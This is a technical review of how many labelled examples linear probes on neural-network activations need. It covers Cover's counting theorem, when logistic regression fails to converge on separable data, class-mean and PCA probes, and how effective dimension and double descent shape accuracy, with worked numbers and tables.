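# How many labelled examples a linear probe needs, and when to reduce dimension first

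## What a probe estimates and what a small dataset puts at risk

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on the activations of a neural network while the network stays fixed. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input or one token (a word or piece of a word). If a probe can predict a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true or an email is spam, researchers take this as evidence that the network encodes the property at that layer. Engineers also use probes to monitor deployed language models with little extra compute, and some researchers steer a model's behavior by adding a probe's weight vector to the activations.

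An activation in a current language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but there are often only tens or hundreds of labelled examples. When dimensions outnumber examples, a linear rule can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on the training data is very weak evidence that the activations encode the property. Too few labels can also hide a property that is there. On a control task in *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of forward-looking representations in language models, the probe's score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 items to 421 and then 852.

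### Where probes come from and what they measure

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network. On ResNet-50, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block.

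A probe measures how well a weighted sum of the activation's numbers can recover the property. As Alain and Bengio explained, it does not measure information, so that result is possible even though later layers cannot hold more information about the image than earlier ones do. Similarly, a photograph's raw bytes contain everything the photograph does, but nobody would spot the lion by reading them.

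Training a probe on $n$ labelled examples gives an estimate of the best linear rule for the property over all inputs of the relevant kind. Nobody observes that rule directly. We expect a good linear rule to exist because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) survey the evidence in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* and find much stronger support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, than for the strong version, that all of them are.

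### Four ways to get a direction

Example $i$ has an activation $x_i$, which is a vector of $d$ numbers, and a label $y_i$, which is 0 or 1. We call $d$ the width of the activation. A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ for an activation $x$, where $w$ is a weight vector and $b$ is an offset. The methods below differ in how they choose $w$.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, $p(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$, and picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. (With more than two classes, the softmax function plays the same part.) Most people add a ridge penalty, which is a cost on the squared length of the weight vector. The probe then minimises

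$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form and tunes $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, on a development set. Without the penalty, the loss has no finite minimum when the training points are linearly separable (some hyperplane divides them without error), because scaling up that hyperplane's weights always lowers the loss. Any $\lambda$ above zero gives the loss a finite minimum, as Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR*. They also rescale every coordinate to unit variance before fitting, because otherwise a few high-variance coordinates would dominate the tuning of the penalty.

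The same penalty also works when a probe predicts a quantity. The probe in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) predicts the logarithm of a number from hidden states using ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$.

A class-mean probe skips the optimisation. Its direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes,

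$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_- .$$

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls this mass-mean probing. For new data from the same distribution as the training data, it uses a corrected version, $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the classes. This is Fisher's linear discriminant analysis from 1936. The plain difference requires only two averages, but the correction also requires an estimate of $\Sigma$, which takes much more data. At a width of 5,120, $\Sigma$ has about 13 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions, its sample estimate has no ordinary inverse.

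Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most, without using the labels. To probe after PCA, a researcher keeps the top $m$ directions as the columns of a matrix $V_m$, replaces each activation by

$$z = V_m^{\top}(x - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, and trains a probe with $m$ weights instead of $d$. A weight vector $u$ on $z$ gives exactly the same scores, up to an offset, as the weight vector $V_m u$ on $x$. Projecting first is therefore still linear probing, with the weight vector confined to the $m$ directions of greatest variance.

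*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses PCA to project activations onto 64 components before probing, on the grounds that most task-relevant variation lies in a small number of components and that dropping the rest reduces noise. This has to be tested for each property, because PCA doesn't use the labels. For the same reason, PCA can also use unlabelled text, which is plentiful, whereas a hundred labelled activations vary along at most 99 directions. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) estimates components both from the labelled examples alone and from up to 102,400 sequences of a model's pretraining text.

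The suspicion that probes need fewer dimensions dates from the earliest work on probes. Alain and Bengio worked with layers that had a few million features, which they reduced by pooling or by taking a fixed random subset. Their first concern was storage, but they also warned that a probe with too many features could overfit, which would make its results meaningless.

### Typical widths and label counts

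A model's width grows more slowly than its parameter count. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built the Pythia family for research on how language models develop (*Pythia*, 2023). Its 70-million-parameter model has a width of 512, and its 12-billion-parameter model has a width of 5,120. LLaMA-2-13B, a common subject of probing studies, is also 5,120 wide. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) lists widths of 896 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 4,096 for Llama-3-8B. Some researchers concatenate all layers into one vector, which has 131,072 dimensions for a model with 32 layers of width 4,096.

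Label counts vary far more. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trains monitoring probes on 10 to 590 examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use as few as one positive example, paired with up to 1,750 negatives. The true/false datasets of Marks and Tegmark range from 354 to 31,960 statements. At the high end, *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) has 36,308 labelled examples and uses 70% of them for training, so for a model of width 4,096 the training examples outnumber the dimensions about six to one.

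The number of items in a dataset can overstate the number of independent examples, which is what $n$ should count. The main probe in *Before the Choice* is trained on 2,625 items in 5,376 dimensions, but the items come from only 226 families. Members of a family presumably resemble each other, so the number of independent examples is somewhere between 226 and 2,625.

### Splitting the labels and scoring the probe

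Training data are used to fit the weights, and validation data to choose settings such as $\lambda$, $m$, the layer, or when to stop training. Held-out data are used for neither, so they give a fair estimate of performance on new inputs. Gao and colleagues split their datasets roughly 64/16/20. With 200 labels, that split gives 128 for training, 32 for validation and 40 for the final measurement.

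Tyagi and Heimersheim use no validation set in their main experiments and fix the settings in advance, because someone with only a handful of positive examples cannot spare any for validation. Other designs use more labels than those in the training set. Checkervarty decides when to stop training by checking a development set, separate from the evaluation data, of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations, depending on the concept. A probe trained on 80 examples in that setting therefore also relies on hundreds of other labels.

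Choosing a layer also uses up labels. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computes class-mean probes for 6 datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all, and keeps the best one per dataset. The best score is partly due to luck, so it tends to overestimate how well the chosen probe performs. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* acknowledges that its choice of layer was not fully separate from the held-out probe data, so it treats its results as evidence that the labels are recoverable, not as an unbiased estimate for the best layer.

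The score is usually accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly at a given threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The two can differ widely. If 95% of emails are legitimate, a rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 0.5. Conversely, a probe may rank every positive above every negative on a new dataset, but a shift in the activations may leave its threshold in the wrong place. Its AUROC is then 1, while its accuracy may be 50%. For monitors, which need to keep false alarms rare, Tyagi and Heimersheim add the share of positives that the probe catches at a false-positive rate of 1%. Measuring this takes at least 100 held-out negatives, because with fewer,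 a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%.

### Four meanings of "enough data"

People who ask whether they have enough labels may be asking any of four things:

- whether the labels suffice to fit a good probe
- whether they suffice to measure how good it is
- whether they suffice to tell it apart from a rival probe
- whether they suffice to identify a stable direction

An invented case shows how far apart the answers can lie. Take activations with $d = 512$ and two equally common classes. Suppose that the class means are four standard deviations apart and that the rest of the variation is Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. The best possible linear rule classifies $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, of new examples correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A class-mean probe trained on $n$ examples points along the true direction plus some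 sampling noise, to which each dimension contributes a little, and its accuracy on new data is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{4 + d/n}}\right).$$

With 200 training examples this comes to 94%. For many purposes that is a good probe, and 200 labels were enough to fit it.

Telling whether a probe is good requires enough held-out examples to measure its accuracy precisely. An accuracy of 94% measured on 50 held-out examples has a 95% margin of error of nearly seven percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 540 held-out examples.

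Suppose a second probe has a true accuracy of 92%, and exactly one of the two probes is right on 8% of inputs. A researcher then needs close to 1,600 held-out examples to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Real comparisons can require more. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, compared probes for verb tense on two text encoders, BERT and the older GloVe word vectors, and found that 1,024 test items were too few to separate them reliably but 4,096 were enough.

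A probe can classify accurately even when its direction is poorly estimated. Two class-mean probes trained on separate samples of 200 examples will both classify 94% of new examples correctly, but the cosine between their weight vectors will be only about $4/(4 + d/n) = 0.61$, an angle of about 52 degrees. Raising the cosine to 0.9 takes about 1,150 examples in each sample. An imprecise direction matters little for a spam filter, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to steer a model or claim to have found its "truth direction".

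Direction stability is the similarity between a probe's weight vectors when it is retrained on resampled data, and it depends on how researchers resample. Gao and colleagues drop a random 20% of the examples and refit the probe, repeat this twenty times, and average the absolute cosines between all pairs of weight vectors. Any two of those training sets share most of their examples. In the invented case above, this procedure would give about 0.91 for the probe that scores 0.61 across separate samples. Such a high score shows that the direction changes little when some examples are removed, but not that a fresh dataset would lead to the same direction.

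More labels do not always settle which direction to use, either. Marks and Tegmark trained logistic and class-mean probes on statements about cities, then shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along each direction to see whether the model would start treating false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the class-mean direction 0.77, although the two probes classified those statements about equally well. Sampling noise may not be the only cause, because the two methods estimate different things. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel interference from other features, and Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes it converges to the corrected direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ rather than the plain difference of means. The size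 of the gap also depends on the model, since the same test on the larger LLaMA-2-70B gave 0.55 for the logistic direction and 0.58 for the class-mean direction.

### The practical choice

Someone with 200 labels and activations of width 5,120 can collect more labels, penalise the weights, average each class, or reduce the dimension first. Only collecting labels adds information about the property, but it often costs the most. The other options restrict the weight vector, and each assumes something about where the property lies. A ridge penalty favours short weight vectors, so in practice the probe relies more on directions where the activations vary a lot. Averaging assumes that the difference of means is a good direction without further adjustment. PCA goes further than ridge and sets the weight on low-variance directions to exactly zero. These methods can be combined, and *Rhetorical Questions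 in LLM Representations* runs several kinds of probe inside one PCA space.

Five kinds of evidence are relevant to the choice. Theorems show what follows from stated assumptions about activations, though real activations meet those assumptions only roughly. Learning curves, which plot held-out performance against the number of training examples, show how many labels a particular probe needed for a particular concept and model. Head-to-head comparisons show which method did better on the same data with the same labels. Control experiments, such as those with random labels, show how well a probe can score when the network has not learned the property. Studies of measurement error show how large a difference must be for a held-out set of a given size to detect it.

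## Theory of fitting: when a linear probe can separate any labels

A counting theorem from the 1960s shows exactly how many examples a linear probe can fit whatever their labels.

### Cover's counting theorem

Take $n$ activations of width $d$ and give each one of two labels. There are $2^n$ ways to do this. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of these labellings a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

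$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

Researchers usually cite the theorem from Cover's journal article *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965). It requires only that the points are in general position, which means that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Random points from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability 1, and their exact locations don't affect the number of labellings a linear probe can separate.

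For four points in the plane ($d = 2$), we can count the separable labellings by hand. An arrow through the origin labels the points on its left positive and those on its right negative. As the arrow makes one full turn, the line along it passes over each point twice, and each pass flips that point's label. This produces 8 of the 16 possible labellings, which matches the formula, $2(1 + 3) = 8$.

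For higher dimensions, Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation that adds one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first $n$ points. If one of its separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, tilting that hyperplane slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so $C(n,d-1)$ of the old labellings count twice, and

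$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1).$$

A single point has two labellings, and applying the rule repeatedly from there gives Cover's sum.

Probes normally also have an offset $b$. Appending a constant 1 to every activation turns the offset into one more weight, so the count for a probe with an offset is $C(n,d+1)$. For four points in the plane, this is $2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can separate are those that give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other label.

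Dividing by $2^n$ gives the fraction of labellings that a probe with an offset can separate:

$$\frac{C(n,d+1)}{2^n} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This is the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $n \le d+1$, there are at most $d$ tosses, so the probability is 1 and every labelling is separable. When $n = 2(d+1)$, there are $2d+1$ tosses, so by symmetry the probability is exactly one half.

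At large widths, the fraction of labelings that a linear probe can separate drops abruptly around two examples per weight. For $d = 4{,}096$, it is about 98.5% at 8,000 examples, one half at 8,194 and about 1.2% at 8,400. Cover therefore called this ratio the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

### 200 labels in 4,096 dimensions

With 200 examples at a width of 4,096, a linear probe can separate all $2^{200}$ (about $10^{60}$) possible labellings if the points are in general position. Requiring a score of exactly 1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one gives 200 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. For such points, these equations always have a solution, and that solution separates the two classes.

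Perfect training accuracy is therefore guaranteed whether the labels record the truth of statements or the results of coin flips, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Only held-out data can do that, ideally with a probe trained on random labels for comparison.

Real activations can violate general position. At a language model's input layer, two statements that end in the same token can have the same activation at that token, and no probe can separate them if their labels differ. Real data also have structure that the theorem does not account for. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) note in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data* that Cover's approach has proved hard to extend.

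Uneven variance does not prevent separation. Activations may vary a thousand times more along some directions than along others, but Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, point out that an invertible linear map does not change whether a separating hyperplane exists. The probe puts larger weights on the directions with less variance. Standardising the coordinates therefore does not make a perfect fit more informative.

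Discarding dimensions can reduce the number of labellings a probe can separate, because the map is not invertible. If a researcher projects the same 200 activations onto 64 principal components, a probe with an offset can separate fewer than one in a million labellings. PCA does not use the labels, so a perfect fit in those 64 dimensions would be strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations. Keeping 199 components would leave every labelling separable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a study of shortcut learning, provides a rough rule. It uses the same formula in a proof and treats the probability that random labels are separable as negligible from about four examples per dimension.

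### Why the weights diverge

Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution on separable data, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. Write $s_i = 2y_i - 1$, so that labels are −1 or 1, and call $s_i(w \cdot x_i + b)$ the margin of example $i$, which is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly. If the smallest margin is 1, the loss is at most about 0.31, and multiplying $w$ and $b$ by 10 lowers it to at most 0.00005. Statisticians then say that the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist.

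Candès and Sur recount a 1984 theorem by Albert and Anderson that a finite estimate exists exactly when the two classes overlap, meaning that every hyperplane leaves at least one point strictly on the wrong side. If some hyperplane makes no errors, no finite estimate exists, even if some points lie exactly on that hyperplane. Linear programming can check whether the classes in a dataset overlap before anyone trains a probe.

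The problem is common in practice. Gao and colleagues report that labelled activations from language models are often nearly separable.

### How signal moves the threshold

Cover's fractions apply to labels that are independent of the activations. Candès and Sur studied labels that depend on them. In their model, the activations are Gaussian with any invertible covariance, and an example is positive with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta \cdot x)})$. There is a threshold $h$ such that, as $n$ and $d$ grow with $d/n$ fixed, the maximum-likelihood estimate almost certainly exists if $d/n < h$ and almost certainly does not if $d/n > h$.

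The threshold depends on only two numbers. One is $\beta_0$, which controls the balance between the classes, and the other is the signal strength $\gamma$, the standard deviation of $\beta \cdot x$. The formula is

$$h(\beta_0,\gamma) = \min_{t_0,\,t_1}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max(t_0 S + t_1 S X - Z,\ 0)^2\right],$$

where $X$ and $Z$ are independent standard normal variables and $S$ is a label that equals 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\beta_0+\gamma X)})$ and −1 otherwise. With no signal and balanced classes, the expression $t_0 S + t_1 S X - Z$ is symmetric around zero. The expectation is then half its mean square, or $\tfrac12(t_0^2 + t_1^2 + 1)$, which is smallest at $t_0 = t_1 = 0$. So $h = 1/2$, and the estimate exists only with more than two examples per dimension, in agreement with Cover.

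Signal lowers the threshold $h$, so logistic regression needs more examples to have a finite solution. A finite solution requires the classes to overlap, and they overlap less when the property is clearly encoded. For balanced classes and $\gamma = 4$, where the best possible linear rule is right about 87% of the time, evaluating the formula numerically gives $h \approx 0.22$, or about 4.5 examples per dimension. At a width of 4,096, that is roughly 18,500 examples. As the signal grows without limit, $h$ falls to zero.

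Imbalance has the same effect, because a hyperplane can cut off a small class more easily than a large one. With no signal and 90% of examples in one class, the threshold is 0.255, or about 16,000 examples at a width of 4,096. Candès and Sur checked this on simulated datasets of 4,000 examples, 50 per setting. The estimate existed in every run when $d/n$ was below 0.24 and in none when it was above 0.28. Monitoring probes are often trained on far fewer positives than negatives, so their $d/n$ is especially likely to exceed the threshold.

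These numbers assume Gaussian activations. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical distributions, which include some with heavier tails, and to other models for binary labels. Activations of real networks may not be elliptical either, so the thresholds are only rough guides. With 200 labels and thousands of dimensions, however, a probe is so far from the threshold that the approximation hardly matters. Statistical corrections for the bias of logistic weights cannot solve this, because the standard ones do not apply where the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist (*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, 2023).

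### What the optimiser returns instead

Software still returns a weight vector for separable data. What it returns depends on how training proceeds and when it stops.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss has a limiting direction even though the weights grow forever. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, state the result for a probe without a separate offset. The direction converges to that of the vector $w$ that solves

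$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

The maximum-margin solution is the shortest weight vector $w$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The nearest training points lie at a distance $1/\lVert w \rVert$ from the hyperplane, so the shortest $w$ leaves the widest gap between the classes. Gradient descent approaches this solution's hyperplane because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the hyperplane come to dominate the updates.

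Convergence can take a very long time. The gradient shrinks so fast that the length of the weight vector grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so in practice training stops when it reaches a step limit or when the loss changes by less than some tolerance. The length of the vector and the probe's confidence in its predictions therefore depend on an arbitrary stopping rule.

The direction also depends on when training stops. If the weights start at zero and the classes are balanced, the first step of gradient descent points along the difference between the class means. For example, if the positive examples are at $(1,0)$ and $(1,4)$ and the negative ones are at $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,-4)$, the first step points along $(1,2)$, which is 63 degrees from the maximum-margin direction, $(1,0)$. The probe classifies all four points correctly from the first step onwards, so its training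 accuracy stays at 100% while the direction changes.

A ridge penalty has a similar effect. On separable data, a very weak penalty gives nearly the maximum-margin direction, and a very strong one gives nearly the class-mean direction. Early stopping, ridge penalties and class-mean probes are therefore more closely related than they look. Two researchers who both report a logistic probe with perfect training accuracy may have found quite different directions.

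### Why a perfect fit can still predict well

The pattern-recognition site 37steps argues that probes with more dimensions than examples are useless and that such spaces should be avoided. Its reasoning is that a hyperplane can separate even random labels in such a space, so there is no reason to expect it to predict new ones.

Cover called a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that separate the training data can place it in different classes. With $n$ training examples in general position in $d$ dimensions, every new point is ambiguous when $n \le d$. For large $d$ and a random separable labelling, nearly all new points remain ambiguous up to two examples per dimension. Beyond that, the ambiguous share is about $1/(n/d - 1)$, which is still a third at four examples per dimension.

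But ambiguity only shows that the training labels alone do not determine the answer. Cover set aside two things that could help: examples of the same category may cluster together, and training algorithms tend to place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Both are usually true in probing. In the invented case from the previous section, with 200 examples in 512 dimensions, a hyperplane could separate any labelling of the training data, and some separating hyperplanes would do badly on new examples. Averaging the classes did not pick one of those, and the class-mean probe was right on 94% of new examples.

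Fitting wrong labels does not always do much harm. Chatterji and Long simulated 100 training examples with 5% of the labels flipped and between 100 and 3,000 dimensions. The maximum-margin classifier fitted every label in every run, including the wrong ones, and its error on new data at first fell as they added dimensions beyond 100. In a high-dimensional space, each example has a component that it shares with almost no other example. The classifier can use that component to fit a wrong label with little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

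They also proved that the error can come close to the share of flipped labels, which is about the best any classifier could do. But the proof requires a large enough difference between the class means, and it requires the width to exceed a multiple of $n^2 \log n$, so it does not cover 200 examples at a width of 4,096. In the simulation, the error rose again as the number of irrelevant dimensions grew, even though the training error stayed at zero.

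## Theory of generalisation: how accuracy on new data depends on examples and dimensions

Irrelevant dimensions lower a probe's accuracy on new data, even when the probe fits its training data perfectly. We can calculate the size of this drop with simple algebra for a class-mean probe in Gaussian noise. This is an original calculation about an idealised model, not a measurement on a real network.

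### The accuracy of a class-mean probe

Take two equally common classes and measure activations from the midpoint between them, so that the positive class has mean $\mu$ and the negative class has mean $-\mu$. Each of the $d$ dimensions adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Now flip the sign of every negative training example. All $n$ activations then equal $\mu$ plus noise, and their average is

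$$\hat w = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,z,$$

where $z$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, $\hat w$ is half the difference between the two class averages, so it points the same way as the class-mean probe.

The score of a new positive example, $\hat w \cdot x$, is normally distributed with mean $\hat w \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert \hat w\rVert$. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies the example correctly with probability $\Phi\big(\hat w\cdot\mu \,/\, \sigma\lVert\hat w\rVert\big)$. The probability is the same for a negative example.

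Two approximations turn this into a usable formula. The noise in $\hat w$ is nearly perpendicular to $\mu$, as random vectors in high dimensions usually are, so $\hat w\cdot\mu \approx \lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The squared length of the noise is also close to its average, so $\lVert\hat w\rVert^2 \approx \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 d/n$. Writing $s = \lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma$ for the separation of the classes, we get

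$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{1 + d/(n s^2)}}\right).$$

For $s = 2$, $n = 100$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the first approximation is typically off by 5% and the second by about 2%. The formula also ignores the error in placing the threshold, but that error matters little when the classes are balanced.

The same approximations give the cosine between the probe and the true direction:

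$$\cos(\hat w,\mu) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/(n s^2)}}.$$

The accuracy is therefore $\Phi(s\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. Two probes trained on separate samples each have their own independent noise, so the cosine between them is about the square of this one. For $s = 2$ and $d = 4{,}096$:

| Labelled examples | Accuracy on new data | Angle to the true direction | Cosine between two independent probes |
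|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 73° | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 45° | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 97% | 18° | 0.91 |

The highest possible accuracy here is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%. With 1,000 labels, the probe is within six percentage points of that, even though its direction is 45 degrees away from the true one. Multiplying the number inside $\Phi$ by $\sqrt 2$ converts accuracy to AUROC, which is about 0.80 for the probe trained on 100 examples.

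Imbalance reduces the number of examples that count. With $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, the noise in the direction is the same as for a balanced sample of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{4\,n_+ n_-}{n_+ + n_-}.$$

Ten positives and 1,000 negatives are worth about 40 balanced examples, and a million negatives would not take that number above 40.

When noise dominates the estimated direction, the number inside $\Phi$ is close to $s^2\sqrt{n/d}$. Chatterji and Long give a related bound for the maximum-margin probe. When the noise has roughly unit scale and the width is large enough, the probe's error exceeds the share of flipped labels by at most $\exp(-c\lVert\mu\rVert^4/d)$, where $c$ is an unspecified constant. The bound contains the same ratio of signal to width but no factor of $n$, so it cannot show how much extra labels help.

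They also describe a 2009 result by Jin for properties that shift only some of the coordinates, each by a small fixed amount. If the number of labels stays fixed as $d$ increases, learning becomes impossible when the number of informative coordinates, $r$, grows no faster than $\sqrt d$. The class-mean formula gives the same result, since $s^2$ is proportional to $r$ and accuracy therefore falls towards 50% unless $r$ grows faster than $\sqrt d$.

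### Why the variance spectrum matters more than the width

Real activations vary much more along some directions than along others. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the noise within each class. The average is now $\hat w = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}z/\sqrt n$, and the variance of a new example's score is $\hat w^\top\Sigma\hat w$, which averages $\mu^\top\Sigma\mu + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n$. The accuracy becomes

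$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\mu + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n}}\right).$$

The width has disappeared from the formula. To see what replaces it, let $v = \mu^\top\Sigma\mu/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ be the noise variance along the property's own direction and set $s^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2/v$. The earlier formula then returns unchanged except that

$$D = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{v^2}$$

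takes the place of $d$. This is the effective dimension for a class-mean probe. It counts each direction by the square of its variance relative to the variance along the property's direction, so a direction with a tenth of that variance counts as only a hundredth of a dimension.

Suppose 96 of 4,096 directions have variance 10 and the other 4,000 have variance 0.1. In both cases below, there are 100 labels and the property lies along a single direction with $s = 2$, so the ceiling is 97.7%.

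- If the property lies along a high-variance direction, $D$ is about 96 and the accuracy is 96%.
- If it lies along a low-variance direction, $D$ is 964,000 and the accuracy is 52%.

With equal noise in every direction, the accuracy was 72%. If $\Sigma$ is known, rescaling every direction to unit variance would lower the accuracy from 96% to 72% in the first case and raise it to 72% in the second. Whether to rescale therefore depends on which directions encode the property, and that cannot be inferred from the number of dimensions.

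A common summary of the spectrum is $(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, which equals the width when all variances are equal. In this example it is 192 in both cases, far below the width of 4,096. It does not depend on $\mu$, so a low value alone does not guarantee that a few labels will be enough.

The cosine between the probe's direction and $\mu$ is now about $1/\sqrt{1 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/(n\lVert\mu\rVert^2)}$. It depends on the variances themselves, whereas the accuracy depends on their squares. Thousands of low-variance directions can therefore turn the probe noticeably away from $\mu$ while hardly affecting its accuracy.

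Ridge regression has a similar theory. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, restate a result by Tsigler and Bartlett for data with $k$ high-variance directions and many low-variance ones. Write $v_j$ for the variance along direction $j$, in decreasing order, and define

$$R_k = \frac{\big(\lambda + \sum_{j>k} v_j\big)^2}{\sum_{j>k} v_j^2},$$

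where $\lambda$ is a ridge penalty added to the summed squared error. $R_k$ measures how many directions share the remaining variance. Up to a constant factor, the part of the prediction error that comes from noisy labels is at most

$$\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}$$

times the variance of the label noise. The first term is the cost of estimating $k$ weights. The second is the cost of fitting noise with the low-variance directions. It is small if there are many more of them than examples, for the same reason that fitting wrong labels did little harm in the simulation by Chatterji and Long.

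The result requires $n$ to exceed a multiple of $k$, and the low-variance directions to be numerous and similar enough in variance. The width itself does not appear. But the error bound has a separate term for the part of the true rule that depends on the low-variance directions, so ridge regression, like the class-mean probe, does well with few labels only if the property lies mostly in the high-variance directions.

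### Why examples-per-dimension rules fail

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, describe the folk wisdom that the number of examples needed to fit a model is roughly proportional to its number of free parameters. The theory behind it uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a family of rules can give every possible labelling. For linear probes with an offset on $d$-dimensional inputs, the VC dimension is $d+1$. A constant multiple of that many examples is enough to come close to the best linear rule for any data distribution.

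A rule such as "ten examples per dimension" would require about 41,000 labels at a width of 4,096. The class-mean formula shows how badly this can miss. With equal noise in every direction, the number of labels needed to come within one percentage point of the ceiling depends strongly on the separation:

| Separation $s$ | Ceiling | Labels needed at $d = 4{,}096$ | Labels per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
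| 1 | 84.1% | 47,500 | 12 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 5,700 | 1.4 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 130 | 0.03 |

Ten per dimension is too few for the weakest of these properties and about 300 times too many for the strongest.

The number of labels needed varies even more when variance is uneven across directions. Take the example with 96 high-variance directions, and keep the width at 4,096 and the separation at 2. A probe needs about 135 labels to come within a percentage point of its accuracy ceiling if the property lies along a high-variance direction, and about 1.3 million if it lies along a low-variance one.

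Cover's threshold of two examples per weight concerns random labels and doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy on new data. Reducing the dimension replaces $d$ with the number of retained components $m$, but it can also reduce $s$, so the number of examples per component doesn't guarantee a particular accuracy either.

### Double descent

For some probes, more labels can make things worse. Consider a probe that predicts labels of −1 and 1 by least squares with no penalty. When $n > d$ it minimises the squared error, and when $n < d$ it takes the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly. In the equal-noise model, for large $n$ and $d$, its accuracy follows the class-mean formula with the number inside $\Phi$ multiplied by

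$$\sqrt{1 - n/d}\ \text{ if } n<d, \qquad \sqrt{1-d/n}\ \text{ if } n>d.$$

At $n = d$ this factor is zero, and the probe does no better than chance. For $s = 2$ and $d = 4{,}096$ the calculation gives:

| Labelled examples | Class-mean probe | Unpenalised least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| 1,000 | 92.0% | 88.9% |
| 2,000 | 94.8% | 87.8% |
| 4,096 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.2% | 92.8% |
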